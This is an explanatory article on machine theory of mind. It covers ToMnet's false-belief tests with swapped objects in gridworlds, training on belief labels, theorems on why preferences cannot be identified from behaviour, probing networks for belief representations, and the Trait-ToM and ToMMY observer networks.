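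They measured the effect of the swap by the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which expresses how far apart two probability distributions P and Q are. It compares each of them with their average M:

D(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M), where M = (P + Q)/2

With base-2 logarithms, the Jensen-Shannon divergence runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no outcome in common. Suppose that without a swap the actor goes left with probability 0.8 and takes each of the other four actions with probability 0.05. After a swap it can see, it goes left with probability 0.2 and right with probability 0.65. The divergence is 0.36. The designers preferred this measure to the more common Kullback-Leibler divergence, which varied more in their tests because it is very sensitive to outcomes that one distribution gives very little probability.

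The actors' next moves often changed when the swap was in view and did not change when it was out of view. ToMnet's predictions also changed more for nearby swaps than for distant ones, but without a sharp boundary, and it overestimated how much distant swaps would affect the actors. On a strict reading, this is a partial failure of the false-belief test, because information available only to ToMnet influenced its prediction of the actor's move.

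The divergence compares ToMnet's two predictions with each other and not with what the actor did, so it cannot show when an observer predicts a change of the right size in the wrong direction. The hand-built test partly makes up for this because it measures one particular move.

Even an unseen swap should change predictions over a longer period, because the actor eventually discovers it. Suppose the actor in the example discovers the swap in column 5, then turns round and walks straight to column 11. The swap has no effect on its first move from the star, so the divergence for the next action is zero. For the successor representation, the discounted frequency of visits to each square, the divergence is about 0.03 with a discount factor of 0.5 and 0.32 with a discount factor of 0.99. ToMnet correctly predicted that actors would correct their course. This requires using both the object's true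 position and the actor's ignorance of it. An observer that disregarded everything outside the actor's view would predict the first step correctly but not the rest of the route.

### Working out how far an actor can see

The designers then trained ToMnet on a mixture of actors with different fields of view, so it had to infer from each actor's past episodes how far that actor could see. An actor that turns towards an object four squares away probably has a view of at least 9 by 9 squares. An actor that passes two squares from its favourite object without turning towards it probably has a 3 by 3 view.

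ToMnet accordingly predicted that actors with a 9 by 9 view would respond to swaps at distances where those with a 3 by 3 view would not. Rabinowitz and colleagues report that the patterns were even more pronounced here than with a single field of view.

Even when a swap happened right next to them, where they could all see it, actors with a 3 by 3 view changed their next move much more than those with a 9 by 9 view. Rabinowitz and colleagues had noticed that actors with larger views were often slow to react. In one example, the blue object appeared directly above an actor with a 5 by 5 view. The actor became only slightly more likely to step up at once, but it almost always returned to the object later. Rabinowitz and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that such an actor can wait because the object will probably stay in view, while an actor with a 3 by 3 view may lose sight of it after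 one step. An actor that keeps going after a swap may therefore have seen it.

### An observer that had never seen a swap

Rabinowitz and colleagues were most surprised by a control experiment. They trained ToMnet on the same actors in mazes where objects never swapped places, then tested it in mazes with swaps. The results were qualitatively the same as before. The actors had learned to navigate mazes with swaps, so the swaps were new only to the observer.

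This is hard to explain. Without swaps, an object that the actor has seen is always still where the actor saw it. An observer can predict equally well from the object's current location or from where the actor last saw it, so training doesn't favor the second. But the observer can learn from ordinary episodes that actors ignore distant objects they haven't seen. That alone might make its predictions of the next move fairly insensitive to distant changes, whether or not it attributes anything like a belief to the actor.

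Rabinowitz and colleagues concluded that ToMnet had an implicit understanding that actors behave according to their own picture of the world, even when it is wrong. They thought this understanding could arise just from observing competent actors that see only part of their world, and did not attribute it to the network's design.

### The same test with a different observer

Nguyen and Gonzalez (2021) repeated the swap test with an observer based on a theory of human memory. The observer stores past cases and predicts from them, giving more weight to recent and frequent ones. They gave it 100 random actors, 100 actors trained by reinforcement learning, and 100 actors that used the same kind of memory as the observer. The swaps took place one to five squares away, and the actors could see up to two squares.

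This observer had an easier task than ToMnet because Nguyen and Gonzalez gave it the distance to each swap, which determined whether the actor saw the swap. The observer learned how often actors returned to the original square at each distance. Nguyen and Gonzalez also measured the divergence between the objects the actor ended up consuming, whereas Rabinowitz and colleagues had mainly compared next moves.

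For swaps out of view, the observer's predictions did not differ significantly from the behaviour of the memory-based and reinforcement-learning actors. For swaps in view, they differed significantly from the behaviour of the reinforcement-learning actors (p = 0.02) but not from that of the memory-based actors (p = 0.11), though the evidence of a difference was only slightly stronger for the reinforcement-learning actors.

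The observer failed with random actors. These actors seldom returned to the original square, regardless of what they could see, and the observer treated this as evidence that they had noticed the swap. The test depends on the actor having a goal, because failing to return to an object is evidence of having seen it move only if the actor wanted the object.

Nguyen and Gonzalez also asked 198 people to predict reinforcement-learning actors in mazes without swaps, and gave them questionnaires on false beliefs, perspective taking and reasoning about what one person thinks another thinks. People's accuracy at predicting the actors did not correlate significantly with any of the three scores. Predicting a gridworld actor may draw on different skills from those psychologists measure with stories about people, although each questionnaire had only four questions.

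### What a full view spares the observer

ToMnet always receives the true state of the maze, including the location of the blue object. Its input also contains everything the actor has seen, so it only has to infer which part of that input the actor did not see.

An ideal observer in this position could proceed as follows. Let s₁ to s_t be the states of the maze so far, and let i stand for a possible type of actor, with its own preferences and field of view. The function ω_i gives what an actor of that type sees in each state, and π_i is its policy. The prediction is then

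P(next action) = Σ_i P(i | behaviour so far) × π_i(next action | ω_i(s₁), …, ω_i(s_t))

The observer is uncertain only about the actor's type. Once it has inferred the type, it can use the known states to work out what the actor has seen. ToMnet doesn't carry out this calculation explicitly, but its training gives it all the information the calculation requires.

If the observer's own view is limited, the states s₁ to s_t are unknown too. It has to consider every state of the maze that fits what it has seen, along with every type of actor:

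P(i, s | actions) ∝ P(actions | i, s) × P(i) × P(s | observer's view)

An observer with a partial view may have to consider a very large number of possible states. If it sees only a 5 by 5 area of an 11 by 11 maze, and none of the four objects are in that area, 96 squares are hidden. Ignoring walls and the star, the objects could be arranged in those squares in 96 × 95 × 94 × 93 ways, or about 80 million, while an observer with a full view has only one arrangement to consider.

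### When the actor knows more than the observer

An observer's limited view matters most when the actor has information the observer lacks. In a reversed Sally-Anne test, the child would leave the room while Sally stayed and watched Anne move the marble. When the child came back and saw Sally go to the box, the child would have to infer that the marble was there.

The maze example can be reversed in the same way. The actor stands on the star in column 8 and now sees the whole maze. The observer remembers the blue object in column 3 and the pink one in column 11, but now sees only columns 6 to 10. The probability that the two objects have just traded places is 0.1. From past episodes, the observer assigns a probability of 0.9 to the actor wanting blue and 0.1 to it wanting pink. An actor steps towards its goal with probability 0.9 and in the opposite direction with probability 0.05.

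The actor steps to the right. There are four possible explanations:

| Explanation | Prior | Likelihood of a step right | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects swapped, actor wants blue | 0.09 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| No swap, actor wants pink | 0.09 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| No swap, actor wants blue but slips | 0.81 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Objects swapped, actor wants pink but slips | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.002 |

The step raises the observer's probability of a swap from 0.10 to 0.40, so it has learned something about squares it cannot see, but its probability that the actor wants blue falls from 0.90 to 0.60. An observer with a full view would already know whether the swap had happened, so the step would change only its probability for blue, which would rise to 0.99 if there had been a swap and fall to 0.33 if there had not.

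The example still assumes that the actor knows where everything is. If the actor can be wrong, a step to the right may mean only that it believes the blue object is there, and the observer has to infer that belief from the same few moves.

Rabinowitz and colleagues did not test any case of this kind. They describe working out "what someone else knows that we do not" as a future challenge for ToMnet, and refer to Baker and colleagues, whose inverse-planning model can handle scenes that the actor, the observer or both see only in part. For example, if a student walks round a building to look for a food truck and does not come back, an observer can infer that there is a truck behind the building and that the student prefers that truck to the one he passed.

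In the experiment where Baker and colleagues hid three food carts from participants, they simplified the problem by telling them how the customer ranked the carts. That left 24 possible worlds, because the carts could be arranged in six ways and each of the two preferred carts could be open or closed. Some paths were still ambiguous. If the customer went straight to the nearest cart, participants could tell where his favourite was but learned nothing about the other two. Several arrangements could explain the longest path, on which he turned back several times, so participants were less certain after it than after a shorter one.

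This inference requires more computation, but people and animals do not necessarily find the basic idea harder. *Knowledge before belief* (2021) reviews evidence that nonhuman primates attribute knowledge but not belief, and that children represent knowledge before they represent belief. Representing knowledge in this sense includes recognising that someone else knows something one does not. The observer in the maze has to go further and work out what the actor knows.

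Giving the observer a limited view does not by itself create the reversed case. In *Perspective Taking in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Labash, Aru and colleagues (2019) built an agent that, unlike ToMnet, acts in the world and learns from rewards. It can see only in the direction it faces, and it has to decide whether to take a piece of food. If it takes the food, it gains 1,000 points when a dominant agent cannot see the food and loses 1,000 when the dominant agent can. The task follows experiments in which subordinate chimpanzees got more food when a dominant one couldn't see all of it. The agent has to find the food and the dominant agent, and remember where they are when it turns away. Labash and colleagues found that it could learn to pass simple tests of this kind. But the agent finds the food for itself and then needs to know only whether the dominant agent can see it, so it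 never has to learn about the world from what another agent does.

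## Predicting what an agent believes, with its beliefs as training labels

In the swap tests, ToMnet predicted only what actors would do, and Rabinowitz and colleagues had to judge from those predictions whether it accounted for the actors' false beliefs. But many beliefs have no immediate effect on behaviour. For example, an actor that prefers blue may also remember where the green object was, but its path to the blue object won't show this. For the last experiment, the researchers therefore gave ToMnet an output that predicts the actor's beliefs directly, and trained it on belief labels.

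### Where the labels came from

The labels came from the actors. Each actor with memory was a neural network whose memory fed its policy, and the designers attached a second output to the same memory. At every step, this output gave five probability distributions, one for each of the four objects and one for the star. Each distribution covered 122 options: the 121 squares of the maze and the possibility that the object was absent.

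The designers trained these reports towards the true state of the world, using the log loss. This training can still produce false beliefs, because the actor cannot see all of the maze and minimises its expected loss by reporting how likely each square is given what it has seen. An ideal actor on the star would report the probability of 0.925 calculated earlier for the blue object's old square. That report is wrong if a swap has just happened out of sight.

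ToMnet never receives the reports as input. It sees the maze and the actor's moves, as before, and has to predict the reports. For each object k, it gives a distribution b̂ₖ over the same 122 options, and its loss is the cross-entropy between this and the actor's report bₖ:

L = −Σₖ Σₛ bₖ(s) log b̂ₖ(s)

Suppose an actor has seen all four objects and reports 0.925 for the blue object's old square and 0.025 for each of the other three objects' squares. The blue object has moved to one of those three squares. If ToMnet predicts the report exactly, its loss for the blue object is 0.35, the lowest possible value. If it instead gives 0.925 to the object's true square and 0.025 to each of the others, its loss is 3.60. The loss therefore trains ToMnet to predict what the actor reports, even when ToMnet's input shows that the report is wrong.

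### Results for different fields of view

Rabinowitz and colleagues trained a single ToMnet on actors with different fields of view, from blind actors to ones that saw 9 by 9 squares. They again compared episodes with and without a swap, this time measuring how much the swap changed the actors' reported beliefs. Actors with smaller views were more likely to report false beliefs, since they missed more swaps. ToMnet predicted this, and predicted that actors with a 9 by 9 view would update their beliefs after more distant swaps than actors with a 3 by 3 view. As with its predictions of movement, the predicted effect didn't drop sharply enough at the edge of the actor's view, so ToMnet predicted that some swaps just out of view would affect the actor's beliefs. The evidence consists of example maps and plots of these changes. The paper gives losses for the predictions of actions, objects consumed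 and the successor representation, but not for the belief predictions.

When ToMnet was trained with an information bottleneck like the one that had revealed the wall-followers, two numbers in the character embedding represented the actor's field of view and three represented its preferred object. Blind actors were easy to tell from those with a 3 by 3 view, but actors with 7 by 7 and 9 by 9 views were harder to tell apart, either because their past behaviour hardly differed or because separating them did little to improve ToMnet's predictions.

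How the designers made the labels limits what ToMnet could learn from them. To the extent that training succeeds, it removes every error an actor could have avoided given what it had seen. The false beliefs that remain mostly come from changes the actor missed. An observer that can work out what the actor has seen can then approximate the label well from the history of the maze, without knowing anything else about the actor's mind. This is enough to predict Sally's false belief, but not the beliefs of someone who has misremembered, was told something untrue or refuses to accept the evidence.

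### Reports that do not cause actions

Rabinowitz and colleagues point out that the reported beliefs are "not causal" to the policy. The memory feeds the policy and the reporting output separately:

memory → next action

memory → reported belief

The actor would make the same moves if the designers disconnected the reporting output after training. The two outputs usually agree because they draw on the same memory, but they can use different parts of it. A network could keep both a detailed map, which the reporting output reads, and a simple instruction such as "go left after the star", which the policy reads. If the network updated only the map after the actor saw a swap, the reporting output would give the right square but the actor would walk to the wrong one.

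In a mild case of this from the experiments, the actor that was slow to turn towards a blue object directly above it changed its report at once. An observer could therefore predict the report correctly and still be wrong about the actor's next move.

Learning to report their beliefs may also have changed the actors. They were trained on the reporting loss and the rewards together, so the reporting loss presumably pushed their memory to keep track of objects that the policy could have ignored. Actors trained on rewards alone might have memories that are harder to describe as beliefs.

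### Why the method does not scale

Rabinowitz and colleagues give two reasons why this method will probably not work outside the laboratory in its present form. The first is that training requires access to other agents' beliefs. The researchers could build a reporting output into their actors and read 610 probabilities from it at every step, but people say what they believe only occasionally, and not always truthfully. The researchers consider it an empirical question whether such sparse information is enough to train a network. They suggest that an observer might learn partly from its own mental states, to which it has better access. A later system, MetaMind, uses this idea.

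The other reason is that nobody can predict another agent's beliefs about everything. ToMnet has one output for each of a set of objects chosen in advance, whereas a person can answer questions about what Sally believes about the basket, the weather or Anne. Rabinowitz and colleagues propose a summary of the actor's beliefs that an observer could query as needed.

ToMnet predicts a separate distribution for each object, so it cannot express how beliefs about different objects depend on each other. For example, an actor may think that either the blue and pink objects have traded places or neither has moved. A complete description would need a probability for every combination of locations, which is impractical even for five objects because 122 options for each give about 27 billion combinations.

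### Two explanations for one path

Without belief labels, an observer has only behaviour to go on. In the corridor from the first section, the blue block is at the left end, the red block at the right end, and the actor sees two squares in either direction. It leaves the star in square 5 and walks left. Here are three explanations:

| Desire | Belief | In square 3, where the left block comes into view |
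|---|---|---|
| Blue | The blue block is on the left | Continues left |
| Red | The red block is on the left | Sees its mistake and turns round |
| Red | The red block is on the left, because it takes blue for red and red for blue | Continues left |

All three actors are equally likely to take each step on the way to square 3, so under Bayes' rule the observer's probabilities stay where they started, however many steps it watches. Square 3 rules out the simple mistake about location. But nothing in this or any other corridor separates the actor that wants blue from the one that confuses the colours, because they behave alike everywhere. If the observer starts with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 for these two, the ratio will still be 9 to 1 after a million episodes.

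Three quarters of the trained networks in Rabinowitz and colleagues' experiments fit the description of the colour-confused actor, because they are copies whose input channels the designers had swapped. If a network that sought blue now goes to pink, one can say that it wants pink, or that it wants blue and mistakes pink for blue. The designers classed it as preferring pink, which is the natural choice, but its behaviour is consistent with both descriptions. Its reports do not settle the matter either, because the reporting output has a separate map for each object, and whoever swaps the inputs also decides whether to swap those maps.

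### A planner for every reward

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a general result of this kind. They split an agent into a reward function R, which says what it wants, and a planner p, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the agent's rationality and all its biases, including its false beliefs. The observer knows the agent's policy π completely, so it can already predict every action, and looks for a pair that would produce it:

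p(R) = π

Their first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function, there is a planner that produces π from that reward function. One such planner outputs π whatever the reward function is, which proves the theorem. More observation cannot help identify the reward function, because the observer already knows the whole policy. The result extends to partially observable worlds if each state includes the history so far.

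Take an actor that always walks to the blue block. At least four pairs fit its behaviour:

- It wants the blue block and plans well.
- It wants to avoid the blue block and plans as badly as possible.
- It wants nothing, and its planner ignores rewards.
- It gets a reward for each individual step that it happens to take, and always picks the action with the highest immediate reward.

The usual solution to such problems is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair. Running a pair's planner on its reward produces the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. The last two pairs on the list are little more than the policy and a few lines of code, so they are about as simple as a pair can be. The second pair is about as simple as the first, because reversing the sign of both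 the reward and the planner takes only a few symbols.

They also argue that for humans the sensible explanation is more complex than these absurd ones, because it has to specify the exact strength of every bias. They don't prove this, and all such comparisons depend on the programming language. For a gridworld actor that really does plan its route to a block, the sensible pair is also short, so the pairs are roughly tied and simplicity still can't determine which is right.

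People constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and they often agree in these judgments. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude from this that people must share assumptions they did not get from observation. They call these assumptions normative because they concern what counts as reasonable behaviour.

The theorem concerns an observer that already predicts an actor's actions perfectly, and it shows that learning the actor's whole policy is not enough to find out what the actor believes. Accurate action predictions from ToMnet therefore don't establish that it has learned the actor's beliefs, though the theorem does not limit how accurate those predictions can be.

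### Assuming that the actor is rational

The standard reply is to assume that actors choose well, perhaps with some random errors, as inverse planning does. This excludes the actor that plans as badly as possible. But even for a perfectly rational actor, many reward functions lead to the same behaviour. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out how large this family is. Let Φ assign an arbitrary number to each state, let γ be the discount factor and s′ the next state, and add this term to the reward for each step:

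Φ(s) − γ E[Φ(s′)]

Over a long episode, the amount added in one step for arriving in a state cancels the amount subtracted for that state in an adjacent step. This leaves only the value of the starting state, which the actor cannot change. Its best policy therefore stays the same, and we cannot identify the right Φ from any amount of data about that policy.

Random errors are also ambiguous. In the first section, an actor seeking the blue block had a 0.09 probability of stepping right, away from it, and Baker and colleagues would count such a step as a lapse. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) compares that approach with one from economics that uses the same formula for the probabilities. In the economists' models, people never err. They act on passing preferences that the researcher cannot observe, so their choices only look random to the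 researcher. A step to the right may therefore be a mistake or reflect a preference the observer cannot see, and the probabilities are the same in both cases.

### Watching the actor in more environments

Watching the agent in a second corridor might rule out some of the explanations that the first leaves open. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) works out how well an observer can use an agent's behaviour in one environment to predict what it would do in another, under generous assumptions. The agent maximises a reward that the observer can see, and its beliefs about the effects of its actions are correct in the environment where the observer watches it.

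In their main example, an AI system chooses between treatments A and B. In the observed population, A works for 60% of patients and B for 40%, and the system knows this. It then has to treat patients whose blood pressure another drug has fixed at a certain level. Bellot and colleagues construct two sets of beliefs that agree on everything in the original data:

| | Treatment A works for | Treatment B works for | Best choice |
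|---|---|---|---|
| Original patients, both sets of beliefs | 60% | 40% | A |
| New patients, first set | 80% | 20% | A |
| New patients, second set | 40% | 80% | B |

Before any observation, the advantage that the system expects from A among the new patients could be anything from −1 to 1. The system's behaviour so far narrows that range to between −0.4 and 0.8. The range still includes both positive and negative values, so the observer cannot predict the choice.

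Observing the agent in further environments where its beliefs are correct narrows the range. Bellot and colleagues also found cases where behaviour gives no information. If the agent learns that something about blood pressure has changed without learning what, the observer cannot rule out either treatment. The observer also cannot find out whether the agent considers its decisions fair, in the sense that a patient would have done equally well as a member of another group. This belief is about what would have happened to the same patient under other circumstances, and every pattern of behaviour is compatible with the agent believing that its decisions are fair.

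These limits matter for ToMnet because its test actors closely resembled its training actors. If the environment stays the same, an observer can predict an actor's actions well with the wrong account of its beliefs. The error will show only when something changes so that the right and wrong accounts lead to different predictions.

### Adding a few labels

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to get round the theorem by learning the planner from data. They assumed that an actor plans in the same way in similar environments. This alone is not enough, because an actor that seeks a reward and one that plans badly and has the opposite reward still look the same in every environment. They therefore added one of two further assumptions:

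- The actor is close to rational. The researchers first trained a neural network to imitate a perfect planner and only then adjusted it to the actor's behaviour.
- The observer knows the actor's rewards in some tasks. It learns the planner from those tasks and uses it to infer the rewards in the others.

They tested both methods on 12 kinds of simulated actor in 14 by 14 gridworlds. Some actors were short-sighted, some gave in to nearby temptations, and some had false beliefs about how often their moves would fail. The researchers scored each inferred reward function by planning the best route for it and calculating how much of the actor's true reward that route would collect. The average score across all actors was 67% when the observer assumed perfect rationality and 80% when it assumed rationality with random errors. Starting from a rational planner and then adjusting it raised the score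 to 86%. Using known rewards raised it to 90%, but required the observer to know the rewards for 7,000 of its 8,000 demonstrations.

Shah and colleagues also measured how well each method predicted the actor's moves after the walls had changed. These are the results for a perfectly rational actor:

| Method | Share of true reward obtained | Moves predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards known in most tasks | 87% | 62% |
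| Planner starts out rational, then adjusts | 89% | 64% |
| Same, without the rational start | 3% | 72% |
| Exact planner, no learning | 98% | 26% |

The method without the rational start predicted moves best but learned almost nothing about what the actor wanted. Its score was the same 3% for all 12 kinds of actor, which suggests that its planner's output had stopped depending on the rewards, much as in the third explanation in Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. The exact planner had the opposite problem. Accuracy is an imperfect measure here, because several moves are often equally good, but the table shows that the ability to predict actions may have little to do with the ability to infer desires.

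Like the known rewards, ToMnet's belief labels select one of the many accounts that fit the actors' behaviour. The selected account is the one that the actors' reporting output gives. Whether that account also explains the actors' moves depends on what happens inside the actors.

### Looking inside the network

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player, Alice, who holds a hand that only one unlikely pair of cards could beat. Her opponent, Bob, has been playing very confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and think, judging by the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and think, judging by his confidence, that he has the better hand. She would call in either case, even though her desires and beliefs would be opposite.

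If Alice were a computer program, we could look at her code to see what she believes. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. But this works only if the variable named "chance of winning" represents her chance of winning, and the activations in a neural network don't have names.

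Researchers often look for beliefs in a network by training a second network, called a decoder, to compute them from the first network's internal activity. Kuo, Dabney and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation*, found that successful decoding is weak evidence that the first network has computed the beliefs, because they could decode beliefs even from the memory of an untrained network. Such a memory may hold a jumbled record of everything the network has observed, and a powerful decoder can calculate the beliefs from that record.

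The same caution applies to ToMnet's actors, whose reporting output is a three-layer network that reads the memory. This network is in effect a decoder that the designers trained together with the actor. An accurate report shows that the memory contains enough information to work out where the objects are, but the belief itself may exist only in the reporting output.

### How close the states come to ideal beliefs

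Kuo and colleagues used a stricter test introduced by Mikulik and colleagues. They chose tasks for which they could calculate the ideal Bayesian belief at each step, then trained one network to compute that belief from the agent's internal state and another to compute the internal state from the belief. The second direction is more demanding because the agent's state may contain details that the belief leaves out. Suppose an agent tries the same slot machine twice and wins once. The ideal belief about a machine with a fixed payout rate does not depend on whether the win came first or second. If the agent's state does depend on the order, it cannot be recovered from the belief.

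Kuo and colleagues compared two kinds of agent with the same basic design. The conventional agent learned only from rewards. For the predictive agent, they trained the memory to predict the next observation and reward, and compressed its output into a small layer that was the policy's only input. Both agents usually earned close to the best possible reward, but the conventional agent's internal states differed more from the ideal beliefs. The predictive agent's small layer came closest to them in nearly all the tasks.

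In the harder tasks the difference also affected behaviour. One task had eleven slot machines. One of the first ten paid 5 and the other nine paid 1. The eleventh paid at most 1, but the amount showed which machine paid 5. Both agents learned to try the eleventh machine first. The predictive agent also learned to go to the good machine next, but the conventional agent did not consistently use the information from the eleventh.

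In another task, the agent had to choose between two doors, one hiding a treasure and the other a tiger. It gained 10 points for finding the treasure and lost 100 for finding the tiger. It could give up 1 point to listen for the tiger, which could switch doors between steps. Kuo and colleagues trained both agents with sounds that were correct 70% of the time and tested them with sounds that were correct 80% of the time. The predictive agent lost 16 points on average and the conventional one lost 26. The researchers take this as evidence that better beliefs help an agent generalise, though the two agents also differed in how they had learned.

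### Changing a belief to see if the action changes

One can test whether an internal state works as a belief by changing it and seeing whether the agent acts accordingly. In a similar test, Kuo and colleagues replaced the agent's internal state with one computed from the ideal belief and measured how much reward the resulting actions earned. The reward hardly changed when they did this to the predictive agent's small layer, so the ideal belief contains nearly everything the policy needs from that layer.

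The replacement was meant to carry the correct belief, so it does not show that an agent given a false belief about the tiger would open the wrong door. Such an effect is possible because the small layer is the only input to the predictive agent's policy. In ToMnet's actors, the path from memory to action does not pass through the reported belief.

The corresponding experiment on one of those actors would start with the actor on the star, after it had seen the blue object in column 3. Researchers would alter its memory until it reported the object in column 11, and then let it move. If it turned right, its report and its policy would depend on the same stored information. If it still turned left, ToMnet's belief labels would describe what the actor reports but not the information that guides its movement.

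## ToMMY, an observer that sees one room at a time

Rabinowitz and colleagues gave ToMnet a full view of the maze in every experiment. Researchers at Deakin University later built two observers based on ToMnet, Trait-ToM in 2022 and ToMMY in 2023. Trait-ToM mostly keeps the full view and changes how the observer uses what it has learned about an actor's character. ToMMY sees only the room the actor is in, so it has to remember what was in the other rooms.

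### Traits that set the network's weights

In ToMnet, the character embedding is an extra input to a prediction network whose weights are the same for every actor. *Learning Theory of Mind via Dynamic Traits Attribution* describes Trait-ToM, in which a separate network turns the embedding into some of the prediction network's weights. If x summarises the current state of the maze and the actor's recent behaviour, the prediction network computes

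h = σ(W₁x + b₁)

output = W₂h + b₂

where σ is a fixed nonlinear function. The weights W₁ and W₂ and the constants b₁ and b₂ all depend on the actor's past episodes. Suppose that one number in x indicates whether a door four squares away has just moved. Trait-ToM can multiply this number by zero for a short-sighted actor and by a large weight for a far-sighted one. ToMnet can learn the same distinction, but only with weights that stay the same for both actors.

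The researchers compared the two observers in a gridworld with keys and doors in four colours. Each actor must fetch the key in its favourite colour and then reach the matching door. The actors follow a hand-written script, and at any moment each one intends to find an object, go to it or pick it up. Some search by walking at random, while others guess where the object is, go there to check and guess again if wrong. The actors differ in favourite colour, search method and field of view, with four colours, two methods and four fields of view making 32 types. The observers saw three past episodes of each actor, and during training they also received its favourite colour and current intention as labels.

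These are the percentages of correct predictions for the guessing actors, after training on all 32 types together:

| What the observer sees | Prediction | ToMnet | Trait-ToM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | Next action | 59.6 | 60.5 |
| Everything | Intention | 75.9 | 82.1 |
| Everything except some obstacles | Next action | 54.1 | 55.5 |
| Everything except some obstacles | Intention | 74.7 | 79.9 |

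Trait-ToM's advantage is mostly in predicting intentions. The advantage was larger when the observers trained on only one type of actor at a time, for 30,000 steps per type. When the random walkers came first, ToMnet predicted the guessing actors' intentions with 46.6% accuracy and Trait-ToM with 54.6%.

The mazes in the last two rows contain obstacles that the actors can see but the observers cannot. Both observers' accuracy at predicting actions was about five percentage points lower than in the fully visible mazes. Some of that drop may come from the obstacles themselves, which make routes less regular. The test also did not require the observers to locate the obstacles, so it does not show whether they learned anything about the maze from an actor's detours.

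To test false beliefs, the researchers repeated the swap test with doors. They measured how much a swap changed the actors' later routes and correlated this with the change each observer predicted. The correlation ranged from 0.85 to 0.93 for ToMnet and from 0.86 to 0.94 for Trait-ToM, depending on the actors' field of view. The differences are statistically significant but small. Correlation also ignores scale, so an observer that predicted every change at half its true size would still have a correlation of 1.

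They then tested false beliefs indirectly, through helping, as psychologists have done with infants. An assistant sees the whole maze and can tell the actor which move to make, and the actor always obeys. Just after the actor collects its key, the door it remembers swaps places with another. One version of the assistant uses the observer's predictions of the actor's goal and next action. It works out the best action for that goal and steps in only if the actor seems about to do something else. Another version learns by reinforcement when to step in, and receives a penalty each time it does.

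The results appear only as a bar chart. Actors succeeded more often with help based on either observer's predictions than without help, and Trait-ToM's predictions led to more successes and shorter episodes than ToMnet's. These results are fairly weak evidence of false-belief understanding, because an assistant that knows the goal could tell an obedient actor every move to make without considering what the actor believes. The assistant needs to predict the actor's mistakes only to avoid giving unnecessary help.

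### A memory that the observer can search

ToMnet and Trait-ToM both compress an actor's past into a single vector. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Memory-Augmented Theory of Mind Network*, argue that such a vector soon loses rare events from long ago. They designed ToMMY (short for "Theory of Mind with MemorY") to store individual moments and look them up when needed. It works in five steps:

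1. **Store the past.** A recurrent network reads each past episode and updates a running summary at every step. For each step, ToMMY stores a key, which it will use for searching, and a value, which it will retrieve. The key is the summary of the episode so far. The value is the same summary or, in a version called Bi-ToMMY, that summary joined to one of the rest of the episode, which a second network computes by reading backwards.
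2. **Choose the queries.** Another recurrent network summarises the current episode in the same way. ToMMY compares each of its summaries with the current state of the world and keeps the ten most similar.
3. **Search the memory.** ToMMY compares each of these ten queries with every key and retrieves a weighted average of the values.
4. **Weigh the queries.** A small network scores the ten queries again, so that a moment that looked relevant at first can still count for little.
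5. **Predict.** ToMMY combines the queries and the retrieved values with a character embedding, its latest summary of the episode and the current state.

The weights in the third step depend on the cosine similarity between query q and key k, which is 1 if the two vectors point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions:

weight of k ∝ exp(cos(q, k) / β)

The setting β determines how selective the search is. Suppose the memory holds three moments whose similarities to the query are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. With β = 0.1, the closest match gets a weight of 0.98, so the result comes almost entirely from that moment. With β = 1, the weights are 0.47, 0.32 and 0.21, so the result blends all three.

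ToMMY makes four predictions, and its training loss is the sum of their losses:

L = L(preference) + L(intention) + L(action) + L(successor representation)

The first three are log losses, and the last is the same cross-entropy that ToMnet used for the squares an actor will visit. An outside observer can record actions and visits, but Nguyen and colleagues took the intentions and preferences from the program that controls the actors.

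### Rooms that go dark

The test world is a row of adjoining rooms, and only the actor's room is lit. The observer sees all of that room and none of the others, while the actor sees only a 3 by 3 or 5 by 5 square in front of it. When the actor leaves a room, the light there goes off, and objects can then move without either of them seeing.

The actors follow the same kind of script as Trait-ToM's guessing actors. To find an object, an actor picks an arbitrary position in the room and walks there to look. Once it has seen an object, it believes the object is still there until it finds the place empty or occupied by something else.

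In the simpler task, the actor picks up a ball of its favourite colour in the first room and then walks to a goal in the last one, past balls of other colours. The observer has to predict the favourite colour, which past episodes also reveal. Nguyen and colleagues trained ToMMY and their own reimplementation of ToMnet four times each with three rooms, then tested them with three and five. In both tests, ToMMY predicted the colour better than ToMnet throughout the episode. It was also better at predicting the actor's next action when the actor turned to look for an object. According to *Learning Theory of Mind via Dynamic Traits Attribution*, turns depend on an actor's way of searching and field of view, whereas a step forward is easy to predict from the current episode.

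Neither basic ToMMY nor ToMnet learned to predict when an actor would pick something up, because this action is rare. Only versions of ToMMY trained on a more even mix of actions learned to do this. The reimplemented ToMnet was not trained on this rebalanced data, so the result is little evidence of whether a searchable memory helps.

To see what ToMMY retrieved, Nguyen and colleagues plotted its memory weights for one episode. The weights peaked at the moment in a past episode when the actor picked up its ball, which reveals the actor's preference. But the plot's axis runs only from 0.0016 to 0.0026, so this moment got at most about 1.6 times the weight of the lowest-weighted one. In that episode, ToMMY was mostly averaging over the past, with slightly more weight on the relevant part.

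### Keys that move in the dark

The false-belief task uses three rooms: one with keys, one with balls that serve only as distractions, and one with a box. The actor has to fetch the key that matches the colour of the box, which it does not know at the start.

| Stage | What happens | What the observer has to remember |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The actor starts in the key room and knows where the keys are | The position of each key |
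| 2 | It walks through the ball room | The key positions, although the key room is now dark |
| 3 | It reaches the box room and sees the colour of the box | The key positions and the colour |
| 4 | It walks back, and the keys may change places in the dark | Both, with no sign of whether the keys have moved |
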